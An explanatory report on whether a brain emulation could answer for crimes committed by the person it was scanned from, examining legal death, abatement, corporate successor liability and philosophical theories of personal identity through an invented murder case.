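# Criminal responsibility of a brain emulation for crimes committed by its original

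## What is a brain emulation, and why do old crimes raise a problem for it?

A brain emulation is a computer program that would reproduce a particular person's mind, based on a detailed scan of that person's brain. The idea is also called whole brain emulation or mind uploading. Nobody has built an emulation of a human being. If someone built one and it worked as its proponents hope, it would start with the memories, habits and grudges of the person scanned, and it would think of that person's past as its own, including any crimes.

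It is unclear what a court should then do. The emulation remembers the crime and has the character that led to it, but it has never had a physical body and may have existed for only a day. It may be the offender in a new form, or it may be a new person who remembers committing a murder that someone else committed. If the scan destroyed the offender's brain, the choice between those two views may decide whether anybody is left to prosecute.

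### Emulations and scans

To make a brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain's structure and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it has essentially the same internal causal structure as the brain. This usual definition comes from Anders Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A publisher's summary of his work, *Can software suffer?* (2014), quotes it.

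Causal structure separates an emulation from a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. Similarly, a chatbot trained on a murderer's letters might produce a moving confession without containing any trace that the killing left in the murderer's brain.

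Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a program is an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a wiring map of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. A prosecutor trying to show that a program was an emulation of the accused would need evidence of how it was made, not only of how it talks.

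The original is the biological person whose brain is scanned. A scan is destructive if it destroys the brain, so that the original does not survive biologically, and non-destructive if it leaves the original alive. Today's methods for mapping a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, are all destructive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the process as starting after death, when technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Functional MRI and EEG do not damage the brain, but they cannot pick out individual neurons. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, a 2014 article based on an interview with Sandberg, said that making a human emulation would probably destroy the brain, and compared the act to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

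The technology is a long way from any of this. The largest complete wiring map, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. After excitement online, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. Kyllmann and Keesey's research review *Connectomes* (2026) calls such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a brain works, since they are static pictures. A human brain also has hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons as a fly's. Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, but according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it will be an AI model trained on imaging data from roughly 100 people, so it will not reproduce any one of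 them.

Even a perfect copy of the brain's workings would leave open whether the program had experiences. Sandberg told Live Science that people would probably disagree about whether software can suffer, and that there would be no easy way to prove it. The rest of this report assumes the emulation is conscious and can understand reasons. Without consciousness, there would be nobody to punish, and a conscious program that couldn't understand why it was blamed could no more answer a criminal charge than an infant could.

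### The case of Ana

This report uses one invented case throughout. On 1 March, Ana murders a rival. She is sane, she meant to do it, and the crime carries 20 years in prison. Before she is tried, one of the following happens.

- Variant A: on 8 March Ana undergoes a destructive scan, and one emulation starts running.
- Variant B: the scan on 8 March is non-destructive, and Ana lives on beside the emulation.
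- Variant C: the scan on 8 March is destructive, and two emulations start running from it.
- Variant D: the emulation comes from a scan of Ana made on 1 February, four weeks before the murder.

In Variant A, the emulation remembers the killing and remembers lying down for the scan a week later. No one else could be Ana, so if the emulation is not Ana, the murderer is dead and will never serve a sentence.

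In Variant B, the woman who gets up from the scanner has the murderer's body and brain, so a prosecutor can charge her without any theory of what makes someone the same person. The prosecutor must still decide whether to charge the emulation too. In Variant C, there is no obvious suspect, only two emulations with equally good claims to be her. Philosophers call this sort of case division (also fission or branching), meaning that one person has two or more successors, each related to that person as people normally are to their past selves.

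In Variant D the February scan must have been non-destructive, since Ana goes on to kill. The scan captures her brain as it was at that moment, so the emulation has her temper, and perhaps already her hatred of the rival, but no memory of the murder, which she committed four weeks later. The emulation and the murderer share a history only up to 1 February.

### Being the same person and being exactly alike

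Two neighbours can drive "the same car" in two senses. They may own two cars of the same model and colour, or they may share one car. The shared car is a case of numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. Two new cars from the same production line are exactly or nearly alike, but they are still two cars, so a dent in one doesn't affect the other.

Neither likeness nor identity guarantees the other. Ana at forty is the same person she was at six, though her size, her knowledge and almost all her opinions have changed. Identical twins may be hard to tell apart, but they are two people, so no court would let a murderer's twin stand trial in the murderer's place. An emulation would resemble Ana far more closely than a twin would, since it would share her memory of the crime, but that closer resemblance would not by itself make it the same person as Ana.

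Numerical identity also raises a problem in Variant C. If a thing is identical with a second thing and also with a third, then the second and the third are identical with each other. So if Ana is identical with each of the two emulations, the emulations are one and the same. Yet one may be asleep while the other is talking to a lawyer, so they plainly seem to be two. Perhaps only one of them is Ana, or neither is, or the ordinary way of counting people is wrong for beings that can be copied.

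Many philosophers think that psychological links make someone the same person over time. People remember what they did yesterday, carry out what they decided last week and keep most of their beliefs and traits from one month to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. The overlap matters because individual links can be lost. At seventy, Ana may remember nothing of being ten, but she is still psychologically continuous with her ten-year-old self because she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten.

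A faithful scan would preserve these links about as well as a night's sleep does. In Variant A the emulation is psychologically continuous with the murderer; in Variant C both emulations are. One person can therefore be psychologically continuous with several later people but not numerically identical to all of them, which causes much of the difficulty with copies. On a rival view, a person is a living body or brain, so no program could be Ana, however well it remembered her life. Even people with a stake in the answer disagree. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead or dying in the hope of reviving them later. The respondents thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but they were divided on whether it would really revive anyone.

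### What punishment is for

Legal systems punish for several purposes, and some of these depend more than others on whether the emulation is Ana. The question would matter less if everyone agreed on a single purpose for punishment.

Desert is the claim that a culpable wrongdoer ought to be made worse off because of the wrong, even if nobody benefits. Suppose Ana would certainly never offend again and no one would ever hear about her sentence. Someone who believes in desert would still see the murder she committed as a reason for her 20-year sentence. Because that reason lies entirely in a past act, it matters a great deal who committed the act, although philosophers dispute whether only the numerically same person can be blamed for it.

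To deter crime, the state punishes Ana so that other people, or Ana herself, will expect punishment and hold back. Deterrence depends on what would-be offenders believe and care about, so one could argue that the state should punish emulations whether or not they are the same people as their originals.

Public protection means keeping a dangerous person away from possible victims, and prison does this for as long as the sentence lasts. Rehabilitation means changing the offender, through treatment, education or work, so that the danger goes away. Both concern what somebody is like now. If jealousy and a quick temper made Ana dangerous on 1 March, a faithful emulation has the same jealousy and the same temper, and that is true whether or not the emulation is Ana. It is even true in Variant D, where the emulation remembers no crime at all. (How much harm a program could do with that temper is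 another matter, and would depend on what it had access to.)

Restitution is repair of the victim's loss. An offender cannot bring a murdered man back to life, but can pay for his funeral or support his children. Unlike a prison term, this money can come out of a dead person's estate. In Variant A, the victim's family might recover something from Ana's property even if the emulation bore no responsibility for the crime, provided the property had not passed to the emulation and out of the family's reach.

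There may therefore be no single answer to whether the emulation should be punished. Someone could consistently think that the emulation in Variant D deserves no punishment but should be supervised, or that the emulation in Variant A owes the family compensation but should not go to prison.

### Where the question came from

An early discussion took place on 27 March 1997 on the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits. In a thread called *Uploading (Who is Who?)*, members had been asking which of two copies would be married and which would go to work on Monday. Shawn Johnson asked whom the police would arrest if a man murdered his wife and then duplicated himself. If they arrested only the original, he wrote, criminals "would flock to duplication chambers everywhere", since at least one version of them would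 go free. If they arrested both, the two would have to stand trial together, which struck him as strange.

That is Variant B with a different murderer, and the worry is weaker there than it looks, because the original still goes to prison. Duplication helps him only if he counts the copy's freedom as his own, or nearly so. With a destructive scan, as in Variant A, no original remains to serve the sentence, and the incentive Johnson feared becomes much stronger for anyone who expects to wake up as the emulation. Johnson doubted that punishment had much of a future. He argued that it does nothing to change the crime, and he would have preferred to alter offenders' brains so that they no longer wanted to commit crimes.

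Sandberg replied the same day. He recalled a comic science fiction story in which an amoeba-like alien escaped punishment by splitting in two. Both halves then pleaded innocence and pointed out that they were under age. More seriously, he said that a society with copying would have to redefine guilt and property. He thought copies should divide their possessions fairly and renegotiate their marriages. He also thought all copies would be equally responsible for crimes in their shared past, so the law should punish all of them. He gave no argument for equal responsibility and did not say whether each copy should serve the whole term.

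Robert Schrader, who also wrote that day, saw no problem with a joint trial, since courts often try several defendants together and these two had been the same person when the crime took place. He was more interested in the possibility that one would testify against the other, with first-hand knowledge of what the accused had done. An offender whom nobody suspects would then have good reason not to duplicate, since the duplicate might turn him in. Schrader compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet. His point depends on the prosecutor offering the informer something in return, which he did not mention. If both copies are the murderer, the informer is also confessing and will not talk without such an offer.

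In 2014 Sandberg returned to the subject with a paper on the ethics of brain emulation, this time leaving the matter open. Among the legal puzzles he listed for Live Science was whether all the copies descended from a person are legally culpable for what that person did before the copying. He added, much as Schrader had, that copies would hold privileged information about one another and would be obvious witnesses at a trial. His wording covers Variants A, B and C, but not Variant D, where the woman commits the murder after the scan.

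## Could an offender escape today's criminal law by being destructively scanned?

An offender probably could escape present US and French criminal law this way. In Variant A, the scan on 8 March would make Ana legally dead, and her death would end the case against her. To continue, a prosecutor would have to charge a computer program, and would have trouble showing either that the program is a person or that it is Ana. No court has faced such a case, so each of these steps applies a rule that judges or legislators made for ordinary deaths, and some steps are more certain than others.

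### Is Ana legally dead?

Most US states follow some version of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute from 1980. Under the act, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have stopped irreversibly. New York's highest court adopted a similar definition in *People v. Eulo* (1984). Doctors had declared a shooting victim dead by the brain test while machines kept her heart beating, and surgeons then removed her organs. The defendant argued that this relieved him of liability for homicide. The court disagreed, reasoning that once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning, "no life traditionally recognized by the law is present in that body" (quoted in The Legal Geeks, a blog about law in popular fiction).

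A prosecutor who wanted to keep the case open would argue that Ana is not dead because her brain's functions have not all ceased "irreversibly". Her brain stopped on 8 March, but functions it used to perform, including memory, planning and anger, started again when somebody switched on the emulation.

This argument has some merit, because the brain test requires the loss of every function, and Ana would not meet it if even one came back. But the argument counts thinking done by a computer as a function of Ana's brain. The statute is more naturally read as concerning what the organ itself can do, and the organ has been cut into slices. Ana also meets the Act's other test, which is enough on its own for legal death, because her heart and lungs have stopped and nobody can restart them. *Eulo* helps the prosecutor even less, because it concerns life in a particular body.

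The emulation might also start running an hour after the scan or ten years after it. If Ana's death depended on whether anyone ever ran the file, then as long as a copy existed, nobody could settle her estate or say whether her husband was free to remarry. Courts need a date of death, and 8 March is the only obvious candidate.

The Legal Geeks' post on *Altered Carbon*, a television series in which small disks carry people's minds from one body to the next, considers whether destroying a person's body but leaving the disk intact is murder. The post argues that it is probably not murder, and suggests that legislatures would have to rewrite the definition of a human being to cover such cases. A court that took this view of victims could hardly treat Ana as dead in her own prosecution. But the disk in the series was already in the person's body before the attack and survives it, whereas no physical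 part of Ana keeps working after her scan.

If a court held instead that the scan did kill Ana, the people who performed it would have killed her deliberately, and a victim's consent is not normally a defence to homicide. Their risk of homicide liability may be the biggest practical obstacle to her plan. Today's brain-mapping methods avoid this problem because they start after death, but Ana would have to die some other way first.

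### When death ends a case

Abatement is the ending of a criminal case because the defendant has died. In some places it also erases a conviction. How much it erases depends on how far the case had progressed.

Ana's situation is the simplest because she dies a week after the murder, before any trial. In *Melrose Distillers v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that federal prosecutions abate when an individual defendant dies, unless a statute preserves them. Under article 6 of France's Code of Criminal Procedure, the death of the accused likewise extinguishes the state's right to prosecute. If the police had not yet charged Ana, there would be no prosecution to end and no living person to charge.

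An American dismissal at this stage might not be final. Protection against a second prosecution usually begins only when the jury takes its oath, and murder generally has no limitation period. If a later court decided that the emulation was Ana, a prosecutor could probably seek a new indictment, though this is an inference from ordinary procedure. Someone who fakes her death can still be prosecuted when the police find her, and the prosecutor would argue that Ana had done much the same thing.

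Courts have disagreed more about death during an appeal. In *Durham v. United States* (1971), the defendant had already lost in a federal appeals court and died while asking the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case. The Court vacated his conviction and ordered the indictment dismissed, reasoning that death during direct review ends the whole prosecution from its inception. Justice Blackmun objected that this erased the conviction of a man who had already lost the only appeal he was entitled to. In *Dove v. United States* (1976), the Court overruled *Durham* to the extent that the two conflicted, in a three-sentence opinion that gave no reasons. The federal appeals court in *United States v. Bechtel* (1977) read *Dove* as covering only requests for Supreme Court review, and almost all the other federal appeals courts have done the same. So a federal defendant who dies during a first appeal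 still has the conviction erased, but one who dies after losing that appeal remains convicted.

Some states have moved away from this rule. Aaron Hernandez, a former professional football player, died in 2017, about two years after a Massachusetts jury convicted him of murder and before any court had heard his appeal. Some suggested that he had killed himself and that he knew an erased conviction might benefit his family financially. The trial judge erased the conviction because he or she believed precedent required it. In *Commonwealth vs. Aaron J. Hernandez* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reversed that result and abandoned the old doctrine, whatever the cause of death. Courts there now dismiss the appeal and leave the conviction on record, with a note that it removed the presumption of innocence and that no court affirmed or reversed it. By the court's count, 18 states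 and the District of Columbia still followed the old doctrine.

The two usual reasons for erasing a conviction are weaker when there is an emulation. The first is finality, the principle that a conviction should not stand if the defendant never had the chance to finish an appeal. But Ana's emulation would remember the events and could tell a lawyer what to argue. The second, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quotes from an earlier federal case, is that the justice system "cannot effectively punish one who has died", but whether that is true of Ana is in dispute. American abatement is also largely judge-made, as the same opinion stresses, so a state's highest court could change it for destructive scans without waiting for a legislature. A code provision would make this harder for French judges.

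Now suppose Ana has lost her appeal and served five of her 20 years when she is scanned. Her conviction stands. Death ends the imprisonment only because no one is left to imprison. Article 133-1 of the French Penal Code also stops a sentence when the convicted person dies, though the state may still collect a fine from the estate. Nobody would have to prove the murder again, so whether the emulation must serve the other 15 years would depend almost entirely on whether it is the person the court sentenced.

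The timing also matters to the family of Ana's victim. A conviction that survives her death can make a civil suit easier, because in many courts the family would not have to prove the killing again. The family can rely less on money that a criminal court ordered her to pay, because federal courts have disagreed about whether such orders survive the defendant's death. Several have moved towards cancelling them since 2017, when the Supreme Court required Colorado to refund payments based on convictions that were later overturned.

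### Charging the emulation

Even if a court kept the case open, it would need a defendant. Diamantis (2019), in *Limiting Identity in Criminal Law*, observes that criminal law has roughly treated people as living members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, defines a human being for its homicide provisions as someone "who has been born and is alive". That definition covers victims, not defendants, but it suggests what kind of being its drafters had in mind, and an emulation does not fit either description.

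Companies do not fit the ordinary meaning of "person" either, but prosecutors regularly charge them because legislatures expressly included them in the legal definition. No legislature has done this for emulations, and courts are generally reluctant to extend a criminal statute to a class of defendants that the legislature never considered.

The prosecutor might argue that a conscious, reasoning program is a person, whatever the legislature had in mind. That would not be enough to convict, since a new person who came into existence on 8 March did not kill anyone on 1 March. The prosecutor must also show that the emulation is Ana. If it is, there is much less need for a new category of defendant, because Ana was plainly a person when she committed the murder. Whether the emulation is a legal person therefore depends mostly on whether it is Ana.

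If both arguments fail, the emulation is legally software on somebody's computer. The police could apply for a warrant to seize the computer as evidence, along with any memories of the killing they could extract from the emulation. A program with no standing as a defendant would also have no right to silence, so Ana might escape prison but leave behind an emulation in a worse legal position than a prisoner.

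### How courts tell that the defendant is the offender

Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, uses the term "identity principle" for the rule that a court may punish a person today only if that same person committed the crime. He notes that courts seldom have to think about this rule because they can identify people by their bodies. If the defendant's fingerprints, DNA and face match the offender's, the court treats them as one person. Congress and many states even allow "John Doe" indictments, which identify the accused by a DNA profile alone. When the police find a match, perhaps decades later, the prosecutor adds the name.

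These methods could not identify Ana's emulation as anyone in particular. The scan might include her genome, but a file that describes DNA is not a blood sample from the accused. A good imitation could also talk about the murder as the emulation does, so the prosecutor would have to rely on records of the scan and of what happened to the data afterwards. Those records could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the program derives from Ana's brain, but not that this makes it Ana, and the jury would have no rule of evidence for deciding that question.

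Courts do sometimes consider the mind as well as the body. According to Diamantis, some will not convict a defendant with dissociative identity disorder (formerly multiple personality disorder) if the personality in control at the trial is different from the one in control during the crime. In those cases, a different mind prevents conviction even though the body is the same. They are no precedent for convicting an emulation, which would require a court to treat having the same mind as enough without the original body.

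Diamantis thinks criminal law should stop relying on bodies alone. He proposes that a person's criminal identity should follow the character traits that disposed them to crime, so someone who has lost those traits would be a new and innocent person under criminal law. The emulation starts out with Ana's jealousy and temper, so it would seem to count as Ana under his test. But he designed the test to free people whom the law now punishes, and he allows that in the real world, being the same person may still require having the same body. If it does, a DNA mismatch proves innocence. He does not make the further argument needed to extend liability to a defendant with no DNA.

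### Toomey's narrative account

James Toomey, another law professor, disputes the assumption that the law identifies people by their bodies, at least in private law, which covers matters such as contracts and compensation for injury. In *Legal Personal Identity*, Toomey (2026) argues that private law implicitly relies on something close to the narrative theory of personal identity, which holds that a person is constituted by the story through which they understand their life as a single life. He thinks this explains what kinds of harm injury law tries to remedy and why an agent's duties depend on who the principal is. In an earlier essay, *New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making*, Toomey (2022) concluded that whether the law recognises a decision should depend on the decider's personal identity, not on how well their mind is working at that moment.

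The emulation in Variant A would continue Ana's story without a break. If Toomey is right about private law, and if a program can have a self-narrative, the emulation has a fair claim to Ana's contracts and savings. It would also find it hard to refuse to compensate the victim's family from those assets.

Toomey's argument is about private law, so it does not cover the murder charge. He suggests that his account might extend to other areas of law, but does not claim to have shown that it does. Extending it to criminal law would probably be difficult. Private law, as Toomey describes it, exists to help people flourish, so it makes sense for it to give weight to how they understand themselves. A criminal court cannot give an accused person's self-understanding the same authority. If it did, Ana could escape the charge by sincerely coming to believe that one life of hers ended with the murder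 and another began with the scan.

A civil court might therefore treat the emulation as Ana even if a criminal court treated it as someone else. Lawyers are used to such splits. Diamantis says a company could count as the same one for contracts and a different one for crimes, because contract law and criminal law have different aims. A judge might still lose patience with an emulation that claimed Ana's house and then denied being Ana when prosecuted.

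### Companies that disappear after an offence

Companies have long tried something like Variant A. In *Melrose Distillers*, three subsidiaries of the liquor company Schenley Industries were indicted for monopolistic practices. Soon afterward, they dissolved and became divisions of a new corporation with the same ultimate owner. They then argued that their prosecution had abated, as it would have for a dead man. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because state statutes in Maryland and Delaware kept dissolved corporations in existence to finish legal proceedings, so the companies could still be fined.

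European judges reached a similar result by looking at the business instead of the legal entity. In 2006 a French ministry took a Carrefour subsidiary to court over unfair terms it had imposed on suppliers. While the case was pending, the parent company, Carrefour France, dissolved and absorbed the subsidiary. A French court fined the parent €60,000, and the parent complained that it was being punished for another company's offence. In *Carrefour France v. France* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the complaint. The parent had taken over the subsidiary's staff, contracts and debts, and had itself decided on the merger after the proceedings began. Because the business continued, the court reasoned, the absorbed company was not really "another" company. The judges also worried that companies could otherwise avoid fines by merging.

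Until 2020, France's highest court for criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, held that criminal liability could not pass from an absorbed company to the one that absorbed it, because the Penal Code makes people liable only for their own conduct (International Bar Association, *What is dead may never die*). It reversed that position on 25 November 2020, in a case about property destroyed by accident and a later merger into the storage company Iron Mountain France. Under the new rule, announced in the court's *Transfert de responsabilité pénale entre sociétés lors d’une opération de fusion-absorption* (2020), a court may fine the absorbing company, or confiscate its property, for what the absorbed company did before the merger. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2020), the rule excludes other penalties, such as a ban on practising a profession, and covers only mergers after the decision,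 since companies could not have foreseen it. A separate exception applies where the purpose of the merger was to escape criminal liability.

One could argue that the same reasoning applies to Ana. She arranged the scan herself to avoid trial, and the emulation takes up her affairs where she left them. If economic continuity is enough for Carrefour, mental continuity may be enough for an emulation.

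The European Court of Human Rights ruled out that move in the same decision. It said that convicting an individual of another person's offence, unlike penalising the merged company, would patently violate the rule that only the offender may be punished. Statute determines when a company begins and ends, so a legislature can extend a company's existence by three years to help prosecutors without getting any fact wrong. A legislature does not seem able to decide in the same way whether Ana survived her scan. If it enacted that the emulation counts as Ana, it could still be punishing somebody who had done nothing.

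The penalties also differ. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that a corporation cannot be jailed and can discharge its liabilities only by paying money. A fine on a successor company takes money that would have been at risk anyway, and although it may hurt employees and shareholders, the company itself has no mind that could suffer. A conscious emulation would experience all twenty years of a prison sentence. Carrefour France also chose to take on its subsidiary's liabilities when it absorbed the company, but the emulation did not choose to take on Ana's, unless Ana's choice was already its own.

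Diamantis argues in *Successor Identity* that the law is too quick to pass on guilt even between companies. In the United States, he complains, corporate successors are practically always liable for their predecessors' crimes. He would punish a successor only if it inherits the organisational defects that caused or enabled the crime. To show how odd automatic liability is, he imagines Dr Jekyll splitting into two bodies after Mr Hyde's murder. Most people, he says, would want to know which body inherited Hyde's psychological traits before deciding whom to punish. He thinks identity is an easy question for real individuals, because DNA, fingerprints and facial structure track them from birth to death. An emulation has none of these, so criminal courts would face the kind of identity question that they have so far faced mainly with companies.

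### What a legislature could do

A legislature could close much of the gap without deciding whether the emulation is Ana. The options below are inferences from existing rules, and none of the courts or scholars discussed above has proposed them for emulations.

The most direct option is to stop the scan. A judge could forbid destructive scanning as a condition of bail, prisons could refuse it to inmates, and the law could require clinics to check whether a client is under investigation. These measures would not stop an offender whom nobody suspects yet, and Ana has a week before her scan. They would also be harsh on a dying suspect. If she is right that she would survive as an emulation, the state would be denying her that survival before any court had found her guilty.

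A statute could also suspend the prosecution after a destructive scan instead of ending it, preserve the evidence and the scan records, and allow the case to resume if the law later settles what an emulation is. Texas courts already do something like this when a defendant dies during an appeal. They abate the proceedings permanently, which, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court notes, leaves them "as forever pending". John Doe indictments show that a charge can also stay open for years before anyone knows whom to arrest. The statute would need a time limit, or the emulation might spend centuries under an unresolved murder charge. Delaware's company statute has one, saving only proceedings that begin before dissolution or within three years after it.

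A legislature could also separate the finding of guilt from the punishment. Several states let a representative of the estate take over a dead defendant's appeal, and a new statute could give the emulation a similar role at trial. The emulation would have Ana's memories and her interest in her good name, so it could answer the accusation on her behalf, and the court would not have to treat it as Ana or send it to prison. A guilty verdict would put the murder on record and let the victim's family claim against Ana's property. The court could freeze that property on the day of the scan so that it did not pass to the emulation first.

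Any of these measures would have to be adopted early, because they might not apply to scans that had already taken place. The French court would not apply its merger rule to companies that had merged before the rule was announced, and a defendant facing prison would have a stronger objection to retroactive liability than a company would. The first offenders to try a destructive scan might well escape liability, even if this persuaded legislators to change the law.

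## Must someone be the same person as the offender to deserve punishment?

Philosophers widely agree that, in ordinary cases, only the person who committed a crime can deserve punishment for it. Some make an exception because of imagined cases in which one person becomes two. They think a successor can deserve punishment for a murder without strictly being the murderer. If they are right, a prosecutor might justify punishing Ana's emulation without showing that it is Ana. But a leading argument for the exception applies only to a successor who would have been the murderer if no other successor had existed, and on several theories of identity no program could meet that condition.

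### Locke on persons and punishment

The modern debate goes back to the English philosopher John Locke and the chapter *Of Identity and Diversity*, which he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning that people use it to decide who should answer for an action or get credit for it. He applied it only to intelligent beings that can follow a law and be happy or miserable, which would exclude a company but might include a conscious emulation.

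Locke's test for being the same person is consciousness, which readers usually take to mean memory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005). On this reading, a woman today is the same person as whoever committed a crime last year if she remembers committing it, whatever she is made of. Locke thought that if he lost his little finger and his consciousness went with it, the finger would be the self that had to own yesterday's actions. He also thought that although people may have new bodies on the Day of Judgment, their sentences will be just because they will be conscious of having done the deeds. If someone had to suffer for acts they could not be conscious of, he asked, "what difference is there between that punishment, and being created miserable?"

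By this test the emulation in Variant A looks guilty, since it remembers the murder as its own. Locke himself might have disagreed. In *Является ли тождество личности условием моральной ответственности?* ("Is personal identity a condition of moral responsibility?"), the philosopher Evgeny Loginov (2020) notes that when Locke imagined consciousness moving between bodies, he also assumed a soul. Loginov thinks Locke would probably not have accepted a transfer of consciousness with nothing to carry it.

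Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, objected that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and cannot create it. Ana's emulation could argue in its defence that its impression of having killed someone is a real memory only if it already is Ana, which is what the prosecutor has to show. Later philosophers answered Butler with the idea of quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if somebody had that experience and it caused the apparent memory in the right sort of way. The emulation would quasi-remember the murder if a brain scan is the right sort of cause, and theories of identity differ on whether it is.

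The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid found a different problem with Locke's test. He imagined a boy who steals apples, grows up to be an officer who remembers the theft, and becomes an old general who remembers his deeds as an officer but has forgotten the apples. On Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the test also implies that he isn't, because he doesn't remember the theft. Modern versions of Locke's theory avoid this contradiction by requiring only psychological continuity, which is an overlapping chain of psychological links such as memories.

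Butler and Reid still agreed with Locke that people are accountable only for what they themselves did. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Theron Pummer (2014) uses the name Desert Requires Identity for the principle that someone deserves punishment for an act only if they are the same person who performed it. Accomplices and negligent parents are to blame for their own conduct, the accomplice for helping and the parent for failing to supervise, so they are not exceptions, even though they may seem to answer for other people's crimes.

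### Six theories of identity, applied to Ana

If Desert Requires Identity is true, the emulation's guilt depends on what makes a later person the same as an earlier one. The table applies six answers to Variant A, in which the scan destroys Ana's brain, and to Variant B, in which the biological Ana survives alongside the emulation.

| Theory | A later individual is Ana if and only if that individual… | Variant A | Variant B |
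|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | is the same living human animal | The emulation is not Ana, and the murderer is dead | The biological Ana is the murderer; the emulation is not |
| Same brain | has enough of the same living brain | The emulation is not Ana, and the murderer is dead | The biological Ana is the murderer; the emulation is not |
| Unique psychological continuity, normal cause | is the only one psychologically continuous with her because her brain continued to exist | The emulation is not Ana, and the murderer is dead | The biological Ana is the murderer; the emulation is not |
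| Unique psychological continuity, any cause | is the only one psychologically continuous with her, whatever the cause | The emulation is the murderer | Neither is the murderer |
| Closest continuer | grows out of her closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does | The emulation is the murderer, if a program can be close enough | The biological Ana is the murderer; the emulation is not |
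| Soul or brute fact | has her soul, or simply is her, with no further explanation | Nobody can tell | Usually at most one is the murderer, and nobody can tell which |

The fifth theory comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). A prosecutor who accepts Desert Requires Identity has a reasonable case against the emulation on two of the six theories in Variant A and on none in Variant B, unless Ana's soul has moved into the computer.

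Supporters of the same-organism theory, or animalism, argue from the idea that everyone was once a fetus and could one day fall into a permanent vegetative state. A fetus has no memories or plans, so psychological continuity cannot connect an adult to it, but being the same animal can. Critics reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons move a criminal's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain on which memory and thought depend, into another body and keep the old body alive without it. The person who wakes up remembers the crime and expects to get away with it. Animalism implies that this person is innocent and that the criminal is the unconscious body the surgeons left behind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as hard to believe.

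The transplant case supports Ana's prosecutor less than it may seem to. It suggests that guilt goes with the cerebrum, but a transplant moves both living tissue and the memories it carries, so the same-brain theory explains the case just as well as the psychological theories do. A scan moves no tissue, so someone could be quite sure that the transplant patient is guilty and still think that Ana died on 8 March.

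In *A Response*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit tried to weaken the appeal of the same-brain theory by imagining a range of operations that replace some of his cells with exact duplicates. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent, the patient would clearly still be Parfit. If they replaced all of them, most people would say he was gone and a replica had taken his place. Parfit thought that in between, with half or three-quarters of the cells replaced, the question of whether the patient is still him has no answer, although people feel that it must. He compared it to asking whether a club that stopped meeting, and started again years later with the same name and rules, is the same club or a new one just like it. Someone who knows the club's whole history knows everything there is to know.

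If he is right, whether the emulation is really Ana may be partly a question about how to use a word, and that would be a poor basis for deciding on 20 years in prison. However, his duplicates are made of living cells, and a program is not. One could therefore accept his view about the whole range of operations without extending it to computer programs.

Appealing to souls doesn't help a court either. If what makes Ana herself is an immaterial soul with no necessary connection to her memories or character, nobody could observe where it went after the scan, or even be sure that it stayed put before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on such a view, people might get a new soul every birthday without anyone noticing. A jury that took this possibility seriously would have to doubt the guilt of every defendant.

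### When the surviving Ana is not the murderer

The strangest entry in the table is the fourth theory's result for Variant B. The theory implies that the biological Ana who gets up from the scanner is not the murderer, even though she has the same body and living brain as the woman who killed the rival and clearly remembers the crime.

This result follows from the theory's uniqueness requirement. In its standard form, Parfit's version of the psychological theory holds that a person at one time is the same person as someone at a later time if and only if the two are uniquely psychologically continuous. If continuity alone were enough, Ana would be identical with both the woman and the emulation, so they would be identical with each other. Because both are continuous with Ana, neither is uniquely so, and she is identical with neither. The murderer therefore stopped existing on 8 March, although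 her body stayed alive, and under Desert Requires Identity nobody deserves punishment for the murder.

Suppose the clinic only stores the scan and Ana goes to prison. She has no rival, so she is the murderer and her sentence is just. Ten years later, a friend who has kept a copy of the file starts running it. On a strict reading of the uniqueness rule, Ana is no longer the person who committed the murder, and the state is holding an innocent woman. The friend could therefore get her released just by running the file.

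Nobody would design a penal system this way, so philosophers who favor the psychological theory have reason to revise it. One option is to require that psychological continuity have its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain. Only the biological Ana would then count as Ana, since the emulation's memories came from a scanner. But the emulation in Variant A wouldn't be Ana either, however perfectly it continues her mental life.

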